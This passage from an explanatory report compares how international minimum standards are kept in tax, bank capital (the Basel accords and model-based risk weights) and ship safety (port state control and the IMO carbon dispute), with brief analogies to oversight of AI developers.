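The American tax, however, pools a group's income from all foreign countries. Suppose the same group earns another 100 in a country that taxes it at 25 percent. It now pays 30 in foreign taxes on foreign profits of 200, which is more than the 28 due at 14 percent. On this rough calculation, the United States charges nothing further, and the group pays only 5 in tax on its profit in the haven. A French group with identical subsidiaries would owe the extra 9, because the model rules look at each country separately.

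| American-parented group | Tax on the haven profit |
|---|---|
| Haven charges a domestic top-up | About 14 |
| No domestic top-up, no high-taxed income elsewhere | Up to about 14 |
| No domestic top-up, enough high-taxed income elsewhere | 5 |

This gives the haven less reason to collect its domestic top-up. The haven gains 9 whether the company's parent is French or American. A company with a French parent owes the same total as before, but one with an American parent may now pay up to 9 more and have a reason to leave. A country that depends heavily on American companies could find it worthwhile to drop its top-up.

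The January package discourages countries from getting around this problem by charging the top-up only to non-American groups. KPMG (2026) warns that a domestic top-up that is not charged to exempt groups could lose its qualified status, and might even stop counting as a tax for the purposes of the minimum.

How much that threat matters depends on the second part. Suppose the haven charges 9 to a French-owned subsidiary but not to American-owned ones, and its law loses qualified status. If France still counts the 9 as tax paid, the subsidiary's effective rate is 14 percent and France can charge only 1 percent of 90, or 0.9, which is a weak penalty. If France ignores the 9, it calculates an effective rate of 5 percent and charges another 9, so the subsidiary pays 23 in total. French companies would then have good reason to leave the haven.

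In September 2026 the OECD group moved towards the harsher treatment. Taxes that apply only to companies already subject to another country's income inclusion or undertaxed profits rule will generally not count, according to Mondaq's *OECD Releases New Pillar Two Guidance* (2026). The group promised more guidance on discriminatory taxes before the end of the year. It also published a framework for the peer review of national laws, which countries have so far assessed themselves.

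### Survival or surrender

Some supporters of the tax think it survived the American challenge. Fair Tax Mark's *The global minimum tax is bruised but very much alive and kicking* rejects the idea that the exemption frees American multinationals from the minimum everywhere. Bruegel points out that most former tax havens have adopted the tax, and that the United States accepts their right to tax American companies at 15 percent. On this view, the backstop rules served their main purpose by giving havens a reason to legislate, and domestic laws can now do most of the enforcement.

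The argument is persuasive for havens that host companies from many countries. They would lose revenue from French, Japanese and British groups if they repealed their laws, and the new guidance makes it expensive to favour American ones. The August 2026 count shows no sign of mass repeal, but governments have had less than a year to respond.

Domestic top-ups can also be weaker than they look, because a government can collect the tax and hand some of it back. The model rules count certain refundable credits as income rather than as a tax cut. A company can receive these credits in cash if it owes too little tax to use them. Suppose a country taxes a profit of 100 at 15 percent and gives back 5, leaving aside the exclusion for real activity. If the 5 counts as a tax cut, the effective rate is 10 percent and the company owes a top-up of 5. If it counts as income, the company has paid 15 on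 105, or 14.3 percent, and owes a top-up of only 0.75, so it keeps 4.25 of the 5.

Revesz predicted this substitution, in which governments compete through credits once they can no longer compete through rates. The January package gave them more room to do so by adding a safe harbour for incentives tied to real activity. Bruegel finds this more worrying than the American exemption because it could bring effective rates below 15 percent for companies from any country. Still, this competition would be milder than the old kind if governments could offer the incentives only to companies that brought factories and staff, not just profits on paper.

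Critics see the exemption as a surrender. The Tax Justice Network's *EU losing 5 times Greenland's GDP to Trump's tax conquest* accuses EU countries of exempting American multinationals from most of the minimum tax without public debate. It estimates that the EU loses €14 billion a year to tax avoidance by those companies. That figure covers their avoidance in general, not the cost of the exemption. The objection about unequal treatment doesn't depend on the figure, because the largest economy in the system kept its companies outside two of the three rules and gained an advantage over countries that had legislated as agreed.

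The exemption may also draw company headquarters to the United States. Armitage and Perez write that the arrangement "allows and perhaps encourages" companies to locate there without incurring much of the minimum tax. A French group whose haven subsidiary owes 9 to France has a reason to want an American parent. That incentive weakens as more havens charge a domestic top-up. If every low-tax country charged one, French and American groups would both pay 14 on the profit in the example, and the exemption would be worth little.

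The backstop worked against countries too small to retaliate, but a country that was large enough could negotiate over it. The remaining minimum tax depends on many domestic laws, some of which countries passed because of the backstop. Wolters Kluwer's *The Side-by-Side Package and the fate of the Global Minimum Tax* describes the arrangement as a bet that many countries will adopt such laws. The OECD group has promised to examine the results by 2029, including how widely countries have adopted domestic top-up taxes.

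## How did the Basel accords set a floor for banks without a treaty?

The global minimum tax works because other countries can collect the tax that a low-tax country does not. Bank regulators had no comparable power when they agreed on a global minimum for bank capital in 1988, and they did not sign a treaty. More than 100 countries and territories still eventually adopted the standard in some form. It is soft law, so it is not binding under international law and takes effect only through each country's own rules.

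A bank's capital is the money it can use to absorb losses, most of it from shareholders. A bank with assets of 100 and capital of 5 owes 95 to depositors and other lenders, so it can lose 5 before it becomes unable to repay them all. More capital makes failure less likely. But shareholders expect a higher return than depositors do, so banks usually prefer to hold less capital, and a government that wants its banks to win business abroad has a reason to let them do so.

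### Bank failures, bad debts and Japanese competition

In June 1974 the German authorities closed Bankhaus Herstatt, which had lost heavily on currency bets. Other banks had already paid it Deutschmarks and did not receive the dollars it owed them. Franklin National Bank of New York collapsed the same year, in what was then the largest bank failure in American history. At the end of 1974 the central bank governors of the Group of Ten, a club of rich countries, set up the Basel Committee, a group of bank supervisors, according to the committee's own history. In 1975 the committee agreed on who should supervise banks' foreign branches, so that none would escape supervision, but the agreement did not set a minimum for capital.

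The first papers that the Committee's members received described several countries' capital rules, and *Capital adequacy and the Basel Accord of 1988* (Goodhart, 2011) notes that the methods varied considerably. Even a simple ratio of capital to assets could mislead. British banks' ratio jumped to 7.4 percent in 1969, mostly because they disclosed reserves they had previously hidden.

The debt crisis of the early 1980s made the problem urgent. Mexico announced in August 1982 that it could not pay its foreign debts, and other Latin American countries soon followed. American banks had lent heavily to these countries. When the US government asked Congress for more money for the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which was lending to the debtors, many members saw the request as a bailout of the banks. Congress approved the money in 1983 but also told regulators to set minimum capital levels and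 encourage other countries to strengthen their banks' capital.

American banks feared that higher capital requirements at home would help their foreign rivals. Suppose capital costs a bank 10 percentage points a year more than deposits. A bank that needs $8 of capital to lend $100 then pays $0.50 a year more than a rival that needs only $3. That is a serious handicap when the profit on $100 lent to a large company can be less than $1. Japanese banks, which operated with less capital, captured more than a third of international lending during the 1980s.

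In January 1987 the American regulators and the Bank of England announced a common capital standard. A foreign bank that wanted to grow in New York and London could now expect to have to meet it, even if its own government had not agreed to it. The Basel Committee published a draft accord that December, and the central bank governors approved the final version in July 1988.

### A shared problem or a bill for foreign rivals

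One explanation of the accord is that it gave governments a way out of a prisoner's dilemma. Each wanted safer banks but feared losing business if it acted alone. Supervisors had also come to agree on how to measure a bank's risk, and two powerful countries were willing to lead.

In *Redistributive Cooperation*, Oatley and Nabors (1998) argue that American domestic politics better explains the Basel accord. Politicians wanted to satisfy voters who were angry about bank bailouts without making American banks less competitive. An international standard let them do both, because it passed part of the cost to foreign banks. In their account, the other governments agreed only after the United States used its financial market power to remove their option of continuing as before.

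The order of events supports Oatley and Nabors, since the threat came first and the agreement followed within a year. But the threat doesn't show that the other countries ended up worse off. The accord's drafters said they wanted a sounder banking system and less "competitive inequality" between banks from different countries. A paper from the Cato Institute casts doubt on whether harmonised capital rules achieve either aim, and on whether the second is desirable. Governments also kept the standard and later tightened it after Japan's banks had fallen into crisis, which would be surprising if its only purpose had been to hold those banks back.

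### How the 8 percent ratio works

The accord required international banks to have capital equal to at least 8 percent of their risk-weighted assets by the end of 1992. To find the capital ratio, a bank multiplies each asset by a weight that reflects its risk, adds up the results and divides its capital by the total. The bank in this example has assets of 100, and the weights are typical of the original accord.

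| Asset | Amount | Risk weight | Risk-weighted amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash | 10 | 0% | 0 |
| Home loans | 40 | 50% | 20 |
| Business loans | 50 | 100% | 50 |
| Total | 100 | | 70 |

The bank needs capital of at least 5.6, which is 8 percent of 70. If it has only 5, its ratio is 7.1 percent. To reach 8 percent, it could raise another 0.6 from shareholders, or it could move 15 from business loans to home loans. The move would reduce its risk-weighted assets to 62.5, and 8 percent of that is 5.

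Regulators want that second response if home loans really are half as risky as business loans. If they aren't, the bank has met the minimum without becoming safer. The weights therefore matter as much as the 8 percent. Morris's *Leverage ratio rules for banks* explains that India now gives home loans a weight of about 35 percent. At that weight, the original bank would need 5.1 in capital instead of 5.6. India also sets its minimum ratio at 9 percent rather than 8.

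### Why countries outside the Committee adopted it

By September 1993, all Group of Ten banks with substantial international business met the minimum. The Basel Committee reports that virtually every country with active international banks eventually introduced it, including many that had no say in writing it.

Some of the pressure to comply came from markets. Banks borrow from one another across borders, and a lender in London can check a Bangkok bank's capital ratio more easily than it can judge the bank's loans. Once 8 percent was the norm, a bank below it looked weak and could expect to pay more to borrow. A supervisor who allowed less capital might therefore make its banks less competitive, which reverses the usual incentive in a race to the bottom.

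Supervisors in countries where foreign banks wanted to open branches added to the pressure. In 1992 the Committee published minimum standards for the supervision of international banking groups, under which a host country could refuse entry to a bank whose home supervisor did not meet them. A host supervisor has reasons to use this power even if it doesn't care about the international standard for its own sake, because a failed foreign branch can hurt local depositors and a thinly capitalised one can undercut local banks.

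Poorer countries also had to consider international lenders. In 1996 the finance ministers of the G7 called for effective supervision in all important financial markets, including those in emerging economies, and the Committee responded the next year with 25 core principles. Under these principles, capital rules for international banks should be at least as strict as the Basel minimum. The IMF and the World Bank later began to assess countries against the principles, so a government that might need a loan had a reason to comply.

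It is hard to say which of these pressures mattered most. Market access cannot be the whole explanation, because many countries applied the rules even to domestic banks with no foreign branches and few foreign lenders. All three pressures work better on what outsiders can see. A foreign lender can check that a bank reports a capital ratio of 8 percent, but not whether the bank's supervisor has made it acknowledge its bad loans.

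### When banks measured their own risk

The original weights were crude. A business loan had a weight of 100 percent whether the borrower was a solid multinational or a struggling restaurant, so a bank could make riskier loans at higher interest without needing more capital. A 1996 amendment let banks use their own models for trading risks. The Committee's second accord, Basel II, which it proposed in 1999 and published in 2004, extended this approach to ordinary lending.

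Under Basel II, a large bank could estimate each borrower's chance of defaulting within a year and put the estimate into a formula that set its capital requirement. Supervisors had to approve the models, but many banks had more than 100 of them, with thousands of parameters. The bank knew its borrowers better than the supervisor did, and a lower estimate saved it money. Lall (2014) describes the negotiations over Basel II and its successor as "intense distributional battles" between large international banks, smaller lenders and banks from emerging markets.

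Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, used the German central bank's records of individual loans to test whether banks took advantage of this freedom. Germany introduced Basel II in 2007. Only the largest banks chose the model-based approach, and supervisors approved their models one group of loans at a time. For several years, the same bank therefore had some loans whose capital requirement depended on its own estimates and others that still had the standard weights, and it estimated the borrower's chance of default for both.

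This made it possible to compare two banks' estimates of the same firm's chance of default in the same year, when only one of the banks could reduce its capital requirement with a low estimate. The estimates that affected a bank's capital requirement were on average 22 to 29 percent lower than those that did not, even though a firm's chance of default doesn't depend on which bank lent to it. For a typical loan, the difference reduced the requirement by about 12.5 to 17.5 percent.

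The understatement of risk was probably not an innocent error. Banks charged more interest on the loans under the new approach, which suggests they knew the loans were risky. The understatement was also largest where it helped banks most, for example at those short of capital. If the banks had used actual default rates instead of their estimates, they would have needed another €34.7 billion of capital for these loans, or 76 percent more. Some of that gap could reflect a bad recession, but the same banks' estimates for loans with standard weights did not show the same bias.

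The banks do not seem to have simply rewritten their numbers. Behn and colleagues found no significant change in the estimate for an existing borrower when the loan moved to the new approach. The models did worst on new loans, and they underestimated defaults in 2009 by about 0.8 percentage points more for loans made in the year after the reform than for loans made in the year before. This resembles Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to aim for it. (It takes its name from the same Charles Goodhart who wrote the Committee's history.)

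Large banks that adopted the models also increased their lending by about 9 percent relative to banks that kept the standard weights, even though a large bank does more damage when it fails. The study covers one country up to 2012 and does not weigh these harms against the possible benefits of extra lending. It is still strong evidence that firms will underestimate a risk when their own estimate determines what a rule costs them. An AI developer that designed the safety tests for its own models would have a similar incentive.

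### A limit on the models

The financial crisis of 2007–09 showed that banks could meet the international minimum and still have too little capital. Most of the blame for the crisis can't be placed on Basel II, since countries had barely begun to apply it. In 2010 the Committee agreed on Basel III, which required more and better capital and added a minimum leverage ratio, which ignores risk weights.

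The Basel Committee did not address the problem of banks' own models until 2017. By then many investors and supervisors had lost faith in banks' reported ratios, and the Committee's own studies had found worrying differences in how banks calculated their risk-weighted assets. The Committee responded with an output floor, which lets a bank use its own models but prevents its risk-weighted assets from falling below 72.5 percent of what the standard weights would give.

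The bank in the earlier example had risk-weighted assets of 70. Suppose its models cut the weight of home loans from 50 to 15 percent and of business loans from 100 to 60 percent.

| Method | Risk-weighted assets | Capital needed at 8% |
|---|---|---|
| Standard weights | 70 | 5.6 |
| The bank's own models | 36 | 2.9 |
| Own models with the output floor | 50.75 | 4.1 |

The models would have cut the bank's capital requirement almost in half, but the output floor limits the reduction to 27.5 percent. That reduction could still include an understatement like the one in Germany, which was worth 12.5 to 17.5 percent of the requirement. The output floor also makes a bank whose loans really are very safe hold more capital than its risks justify, and once the limit applies, the bank gains less from choosing safer borrowers.

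### Waiting for the Americans

The Committee's members agreed to apply these final rules from 1 January 2023, with up to five years to phase in some parts, but most were late. According to the Basel Committee's progress report, the output floor was in effect in about 80 percent of member jurisdictions at the end of September 2025, but the revised rules for trading risks in only about 40 percent. In March 2026 the Basel Committee (2026) announced that, on a broader count, about 75 percent had implemented the outstanding reforms or would do so shortly. A&O Shearman's *GHOS Meeting* (2025) put this figure at about 70 percent in May 2025.

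Several important members delayed the rules because of what others were doing. In January 2025, Britain postponed its package from January 2026 to January 2027 to wait for clarity about American plans. Canada's regulator had begun to phase in the output floor, but the next month it paused further increases indefinitely. Investment Executive reported that the regulator cited uncertainty about when other jurisdictions would finish. The European Union already had most of the package in force, but it postponed the trading rules to avoid putting its banks at a disadvantage to foreign competitors.

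The United States was the main cause of the uncertainty. In 2023 its regulators proposed rules that would have raised capital requirements for the affected banks by an estimated 16 percent. After heavy lobbying by banks, they suggested 9 percent for the largest in 2024. EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026) recounts this history. In March 2026 they started again with proposals that would reduce requirements for the largest banks by up to 4.8 percent, according to Holland & Knight's *U.S. Banking Agencies Propose New Rules To Reduce Regulatory Capital Requirements*. The estimates cover somewhat different groups of banks, but the proposals clearly shifted from raising requirements to reducing them.

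Bautzer and Wilkes (2026), in *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal*, pointed out in May that the new plan had no deadline. On 1 December Michelle Bowman, who leads bank supervision at the Federal Reserve, told a House committee that the Fed expected to finish the rules shortly. The Hungarian news site Portfolio reported that this would probably happen before the end of the year. The United States was not waiting for the other governments, though they were watching what it did. American officials have explained the delay and the changes mainly by domestic concerns, such as the supply of credit to households and businesses.

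Lower requirements can still meet the international minimum. The 2023 plan went beyond what the Committee had agreed, so American regulators could cut a lot from it and still comply. The new proposals are stricter than Basel in one respect, because they would stop the largest banks from using their own models to calculate capital for ordinary lending. The Committee does not expect to publish its review of the American risk-weight rules until 2029.

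The remaining rules would not be very expensive on average. Mok (2026), in *Basel III capital hit on G-Sibs jumps sixfold in H2 2025*, reported that they would raise the core capital requirements of the world's most important banks by an estimated 1.8 percent. The effect on particular banks or on trading may be much larger, and the banks most affected have the most reason to lobby. But because the average increase is small, governments seem willing to delay even a modest cost if they think rivals might avoid it.

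Some countries went ahead anyway. India's central bank will apply a revised leverage ratio from April 2027 and refused its banks' request for more time, according to Mint's *RBI rolls out tighter capital adequacy norms for banks from April 2027*. In October 2026 the Committee judged that Switzerland, Australia, Japan and South Korea fully met its leverage standard and that Canada and Britain largely did, the Swiss news site cash.ch reported. The delays affected only the newest and most contested parts of the accord.

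### Did the floor hold?

The 8 percent minimum has held for more than thirty years. Governments added to it after the crisis, and none of the recent disputes has been about abandoning it. How much of this the accord caused is less certain, because Congress had already ordered American regulators to make banks hold more capital. But without the accord, they would have had to do so while their banks' main competitors held less.

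The protection provided by the minimum capital ratio was much less stable than the ratio itself. After Basel II, a large bank could report the same ratio as before with considerably less capital, because it had some control over the risk weights. This could happen without any government lowering its official standard. The output floor partly corrects the problem, but only where governments apply it in full.

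The delays show that members can fall behind when a standard carries no penalty for doing so. If Canada pauses the output floor, no other country can make Canadian banks hold the missing capital. A host supervisor could in theory turn those banks away, but probably wouldn't over a few percentage points of a risk calculation. Market pressure is also weak because few lenders will notice so small a change.

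That leaves each member to judge whether the others are likely to comply, as in the version of the two-state model where only strict states punish lax ones. The heads of the central banks and supervisory agencies that oversee the Committee know this, and they stressed the importance of a level playing field in a March 2026 statement, published in translation by Japan's Financial Services Agency (2026). They again called for full implementation as soon as possible, but could not set a penalty for members that took longer.

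Final American rules would remove the main reason for waiting, but Canada's regulator has promised its banks at least two years' notice before it resumes the increases. Even if it gave that notice in December 2026, the increases could not restart before December 2028, almost six years after the date the members had set.

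## How do ports enforce safety rules on ships registered elsewhere?

Governments can enforce rules on foreign ships more easily than on foreign banks, because a ship has to call at their ports. An inspector in Rotterdam can board a ship registered in Panama, find that its lifeboats don't work, and keep it in port until the owner repairs them. Countries can therefore apply an international minimum standard to ships registered in places that do little to enforce it.

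### Choosing a regulator by choosing a flag

A ship's flag state is the country where its owner has registered it. On the high seas, a ship is subject mainly to that country's law. Some countries register only ships whose owners or crews are their own nationals, but open registers, such as those of Panama, Liberia and the Marshall Islands, accept owners from almost anywhere. A Greek owner can register a ship in Liberia, hire a Filipino crew and carry cargo between Brazil and China.

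Ship registers compete for owners much as US states competed for company charters, a competition that Delaware won. Registers earn fees from each ship, and an owner who dislikes one register's inspections can move to another. The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea calls for a "genuine link" between a ship and its flag state but doesn't define the term. It also requires the flag state to investigate serious accidents, make sure that officers are competent, and have qualified surveyors examine its ships. Under the convention, a country that believes a flag state is neglecting these duties can report the facts to that same flag state, which must then look into them.

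### From certificate to ban

Three conventions contain most of the minimum standards for ships. SOLAS, on the safety of life at sea, covers matters such as construction, fire protection and lifeboats. MARPOL covers pollution, and the Maritime Labour Convention covers seafarers' pay, hours and living conditions. SOLAS and MARPOL come from the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, and the labour convention comes from the International Labour Organization.

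Flag states issue certificates to ships that meet these standards. Many of these states have few surveyors of their own, so they delegate the work to classification societies, private bodies such as Lloyd's Register that set technical rules for ships and check whether ships meet them.

Port state control is a second check, made by the country whose port the ship visits. The inspector starts by checking the certificates and looking around the ship. Missing papers or clear signs of neglect justify a more detailed inspection. The owner may get time to fix a minor fault, but if the ship is unsafe, the inspector detains it until the owner has repaired it. European ports also ban a ship if it flies a poorly performing flag and they have detained it repeatedly. The first ban lasts at least three months.

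Detention is expensive because an idle ship earns nothing. Suppose an owner can save $200,000 by skipping repairs. If an inspector finds the fault, the owner has to pay for the repairs anyway and loses another $250,000 while the ship is idle. Each inspection has a one-in-three chance of finding the fault. With one inspection a year, an owner who skips the repairs gains $50,000 on average. With two, the chance of discovery rises to five in nine, and the owner loses $50,000 on average. Doubling the number of inspections therefore makes repairs the better choice, even though the penalty is the same.

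Enforcing safety rules on foreign ships protects the port state's coast from oil spills and its harbour from ships that might sink or catch fire there, though the state collects no tax from this work.

### Ships from countries that never signed

Under the rule of "no more favourable treatment", ports in countries that have joined a convention should hold ships from non-member countries to an equivalent level of safety and environmental protection. This removes most of the benefit a country could gain by refusing to join in order to attract shipowners. The rule appears in MARPOL, the 1988 SOLAS protocol and several other agreements, according to the IMO inspection procedures reproduced in RISK4SEA's *Ships of Non-Parties*. Non-member countries' ships don't carry the convention's certificates, so an inspector has to judge the condition of the ship and its equipment.

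The rule also protects countries that join a convention. Lo Piccolo's note for users of the Bahamas register, *What is the "no more favourable treatment" clause*, explains that the rule is meant to stop ships from non-member countries gaining a competitive advantage. The Bahamas runs an open register, and once it has accepted a convention, it has a commercial interest in ports applying the same standard to its rivals.

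Each government decides who may enter its ports, so this rule, like the backstop rules in the global minimum tax, works without the consent of countries that haven't joined. It has no effect on ships that never visit a member's port, but these are uncommon because the parties to SOLAS register nearly all of the world's merchant tonnage. For AI developers, the closest equivalent to a port is access to a large market.

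### Why ports inspect together

Ports compete for traffic too. If Rotterdam detained unsafe ships and Antwerp did not, some owners would send their cargo through Antwerp. Fourteen European maritime authorities reduced this problem in 1982 by signing the Paris Memorandum of Understanding on Port State Control, known as the Paris MoU. Its members, which now include Canada, inspect to common standards and share their records, so a ship can't escape a bad record by using another member's port.

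The members also rank flags on a white, grey and black list. The Paris MoU (2026) calculates the ranking from inspections and detentions over the previous three years, and includes only flags with at least 30 inspections. A minimum is necessary because chance has a large effect in small samples. Even with 30 inspections, one extra detention raises a flag's detention rate by more than 3 percentage points.

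A ship's flag helps determine how often inspectors visit. Ships they consider high-risk are due for inspection about every six months, ordinary ships about once a year, and low-risk ships only every two or three years. In the example above, the change from one inspection a year to two made the repairs worthwhile. A good flag therefore saves an owner time and trouble, and a register can attract business by being strict. Liberia and the Marshall Islands, two of the largest open registers, have been on the white list for years.

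### What inspectors find

In 2025 the Paris MoU's members carried out 16,474 inspections and found faults in 9,879 (60 percent), according to IIMS's *Rising detention rates and recurring areas of concern*. They detained ships 688 times. Fire safety accounted for 16.8 percent of the faults, the largest share, and breaches of the labour convention's rules on health, welfare and social security accounted for 10 percent, according to Human Rights at Sea's *Paris MoU report highlights Maritime Labour Convention non-compliance*.

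| Year | Paris MoU detention rate | Bans |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 3.81% | 11 |
| 2024 | 4.03% | 15 |
| 2025 | 4.18% | 19 |

The rise is small, and the rate was slightly higher in 2022, at 4.25 percent (Paris MoU, 2025). Shipping Telegraph's *Ship detention rate for 2024 rises on European port state control body* reported that the number of bans in 2024 was also well below its level before the Covid pandemic.

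Other regions report very different rates. The U.S. Coast Guard's *2025 Port State Control Annual Report Posted* (2026) gives a rate of 0.85 percent from 8,999 safety examinations. The rate around the Black Sea was 9.07 percent, according to IIMS's *Black Sea MoU publishes Port State Control Annual Report 2025*. These figures are hard to compare because inspectors choose which ships to board and authorities don't all calculate the rate the same way. A high rate can mean that more ships are unsafe, that inspectors are stricter, or that they are better at choosing which ships to inspect.

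It is also hard to tell how many accidents the inspections prevent. The Tokyo MOU, which covers the Asia-Pacific region, carried out a record 35,546 inspections in 2025. Its report, as summarised in *Tokyo MoU releases their PSC Annual Report for 2025*, treats the falling accident rate and its strong correlation with the detention rate as proof that inspections work. But the organisation is assessing its own work, and newer ships and better navigation could have reduced both rates. A better test would compare similar ships inspected at different times to see whether accidents became less likely after an inspection.

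### A tank that inspectors can see

The evidence about which kinds of rules shipowners obey is stronger. Oil tankers used to pollute the sea routinely. After unloading, a tanker filled some of its cargo tanks with seawater to stay stable on the return voyage. The water mixed with leftover oil, and the crew pumped the mixture overboard before taking on the next cargo.

Governments tried to limit how much oil a tanker could discharge on a voyage. One limit was 1/15,000 of its cargo capacity, or 10 tonnes for a tanker that could carry 150,000 tonnes. MARPOL also required tankers to have equipment that left less oil to discharge, including segregated ballast tanks, which hold only seawater and keep it away from the oil.

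Mitchell (1994), in *Regime design matters*, compared the industry's compliance with the two kinds of rule and found it far higher for the equipment rule. Both rules gave shipowners strong financial reasons to cheat, since keeping oily water on board took time and separate tanks took up space that could have held cargo. Both also applied to the same countries over the same period, so differences between countries or changes in the oil market can't easily explain the gap. Mitchell attributes it to the design of the rules.

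The discharge limit was hard to enforce at every stage. A crew could pump out its tanks at night, far from land. Anyone who spotted the oil still had to link it to a particular ship, and prosecution often depended on a flag state that had little reason to pursue the case.

An owner who wanted to avoid the equipment rule had to order a tanker without the required tanks, and the builder, the classification society and the insurer could all see this. None of them had much to gain from helping the owner cheat. An inspector in any port could also check for the tanks, long after the voyage was over. In another article from the same year, Mitchell describes the successful rules as ones that prevented most violations.

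A rule can have high compliance because it is easy to obey, yet achieve little. That is less of a concern with separate ballast tanks, since a tanker that has them has much less oily water to get rid of. But the equipment was expensive, and the industry had preferred discharge limits partly because they cost less. Such limits let firms choose the cheapest way to reach a result, which works only if someone can observe whether they have reached it.

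The equipment rule also had a powerful supporter in the United States. According to Mitchell's *Intentional Oil Pollution* (1993), leadership on the issue passed from Britain to the United States, which cared much more about the environment and had far more power to influence others. As with bank capital, the standard became stricter when a country with an important market wanted it to.

### Rules that take effect unless enough states object

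Ships last for decades, and technical standards have to change during that time. Amendments to older conventions typically needed acceptance by two-thirds of the member countries, and many governments never got around to replying. The IMO says this led to long delays. Its solution was tacit acceptance, under which an amendment takes effect on a set date unless enough countries object before then.

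Under the text of SOLAS reproduced by i-law, a legal database, most technical amendments fail if more than a third of member governments object, or if the objectors' fleets make up at least half of the world's merchant tonnage. Suppose a convention has 150 members, of which 60 accept an amendment, 20 object and 70 never reply. The amendment would fail under the old procedure, which required 100 acceptances. Under tacit acceptance it takes effect, provided the 20 objectors have less than half of the world's tonnage.

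Governments that don't object therefore count as accepting the new rule, and shipowners know in advance when it will apply. MARPOL amendments can take effect no sooner than 16 months after adoption, according to *The what, why and what's next of the 2nd MEPC Extraordinary Meeting* (2025) by BIMCO, a large association of shipowners. The procedure applies only after governments have adopted a proposal, which usually requires a two-thirds majority of the members voting. The tonnage test also gives large open registers considerable influence, since Panama, Liberia and the Marshall Islands alone account for more than 40 percent of the world's merchant fleet.

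### Friendly surveyors and ships that stay away

Classification societies helped to make the ballast tank rule work, but they have a conflict of interest. The shipowner chooses the society, pays for its surveys and can move to a competitor if it demands expensive repairs. This conflict matters most where surveyors have to use judgement, such as in deciding how much corrosion inside a tank is acceptable, and less where the facts are easy to check, such as whether the tank exists. Auditors of AI developers would have the same conflict if the developers hired them.

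In December 1999 the tanker *Erika* broke in two off Brittany and polluted a long stretch of the French coast. RINA, an Italian classification society, had certified the ship. French courts later convicted RINA, the ship's owner and the oil company Total over the pollution.

Ports try to correct for this conflict by grading the classification societies as well as the flags. Few societies were in the lowest category in 2023, according to MarineLink's *Paris MoU Detention Rate Dropped in 2023*. Ports inspect ships more often if their society has a poor record, which gives owners a reason to avoid the most lenient societies.

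Grades and detentions matter much less to owners who don't need to visit strict ports. After Western governments restricted trade in Russian oil in 2022, hundreds of mostly old tankers began to carry it under obscure flags, often with doubtful insurance. They load in Russia and unload in countries that don't apply the sanctions. On the way, many pass through the Danish straits, where they have a right of passage. Denmark would suffer much of the damage from a spill there, but it can't routinely stop these ships for inspection.

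China, India and Russia all belong to regional inspection agreements, so these tankers are formally subject to port state control there. But a government that wants the cargo has little reason to detain the ship carrying it. The sanctions may also have made the safety problem worse, because an owner already barred from European ports can't lose access to them by failing to meet European standards. These ships are included in the Paris MoU's detention rate only if they call at a member's port.

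### The dispute over a carbon price

In April 2025 the IMO's environment committee approved the Net-Zero Framework, a plan to cut greenhouse gas emissions from ships. It combined a global fuel standard with a price on emissions (IMO, 2025). Ships would have had to cut their emissions per unit of energy used, with two levels of target for 2028 to 2035. A ship that missed them would have bought "remedial units", at a price that depended on which target it missed. The money would have gone into a fund to reward cleaner ships and help poorer countries.

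The United States walked out of the April meeting and warned of "reciprocal measures". In October, days before the vote on adoption, it threatened supporters of the plan with sanctions, tariffs, port fees and visa restrictions for crews, as The Maritime Executive's *Rubio and Duffy Threaten IMO Member States Ahead of Climate Vote* (2025) reported. Beveridge & Diamond's *Net-Zero Framework for International Shipping Postponed for One Year* (2025) also lists limits on access to American ports. Port states normally restrict access to enforce international standards, but the United States threatened to do so to prevent the adoption of one.

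At the meeting, the United States and Saudi Arabia also proposed replacing tacit acceptance with an explicit procedure, according to Riviera's *International community falls short of adopting landmark rules to cut shipping emissions*. Countries that did nothing would have counted against the plan instead of for it. BIMCO judged that under this procedure the rules would have taken effect well after 2027, if at all. The committee never voted on the proposal, because Saudi Arabia called for an adjournment. Members voted 57 to 49, with 21 abstentions, for a one-year delay, according to GTR's *Momentum on landmark IMO net-zero deal "fading" after talks postponed*.

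Several countries had changed their positions since April. China voted for the delay, while Greece, Cyprus, Japan and South Korea abstained, according to CIMAC's *Extraordinary IMO MEPC meeting fails to adopt Net-Zero Framework*. The timing suggests that American pressure mattered, but probably not on its own. BIMCO thought support had been unimpressive even in April, when many countries abstained. Some governments also doubted that a pollution treaty was the right place for a large international fund. Cleaner fuel was expensive too. In October 2026 sustainable methanol cost more than twice as much as conventional fuel in Singapore, at $48.47 per gigajoule against $22.78, according to Cyprus Mail's *IMO chief warns of another six-month delay* (2026).

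The plan recovered some support the following spring. Ship & Bunker's *MEPC 84* reported that 59 countries backed it as the basis for further work at the committee's next meeting, while 51 wanted to reopen it. Its supporters were still 54 percent of the countries taking sides, well short of two-thirds. Schuler's *IMO Climate Talks Stay Alive as Carbon Plan Survives U.S. Pushback* (2026) reported that, according to the American government, Liberia and Panama were among the countries that supported looking at alternatives. Because so much of the world's tonnage is on their registers, they would be important in any attempt to block the rules after adoption.

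The committee met again from 30 November to 4 December 2026. The United States again warned major flag states, this time of consequences worth "billions of dollars", according to a Financial Times report cited in Shah's *US Threatens Shipping Sanctions Over Global Carbon Tax Proposal*. The committee did not vote on adoption. It approved a weaker text as the basis for further talks, as Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) describes.

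The new text replaces the two levels of target with a single level that would later split in two, and leaves the numbers undecided. It would also let shipping companies that miss their target invest in projects to cut emissions instead of paying into the fund. Those investments might earn a return, so a company could profit from missing its target.

The safety and pollution conventions remain in force, and ports still inspect ships under them. The carbon plan was harder to agree on because it would have raised fuel costs for almost every ship and created an international fund, which the United States opposed on principle. The delay may not spare shipping companies from regulation. IMarEST, a professional body for marine engineers, warned after the December meeting that delay increases the risk of a patchwork of national and regional rules. The European Union already regulates emissions from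 ships that call at its ports.

Talks resume in April 2027. Members must circulate any substantial changes for six months before adopting them, and tacit acceptance takes at least another 16 months, so the new rules could not take effect before 2029.

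## Does peer review make governments keep non-binding standards?

Port inspectors can detain an unsafe ship, but no one has a comparable power over a government whose banking rules are too weak. Many international agreements therefore rely on peer review, in which officials or experts from other countries examine a government's rules or practice and report what they find. Governments often fix small faults that reviewers point out. They are more likely to fix faults that are expensive to fix if a bad review costs them money.

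### How the Basel Committee grades its members

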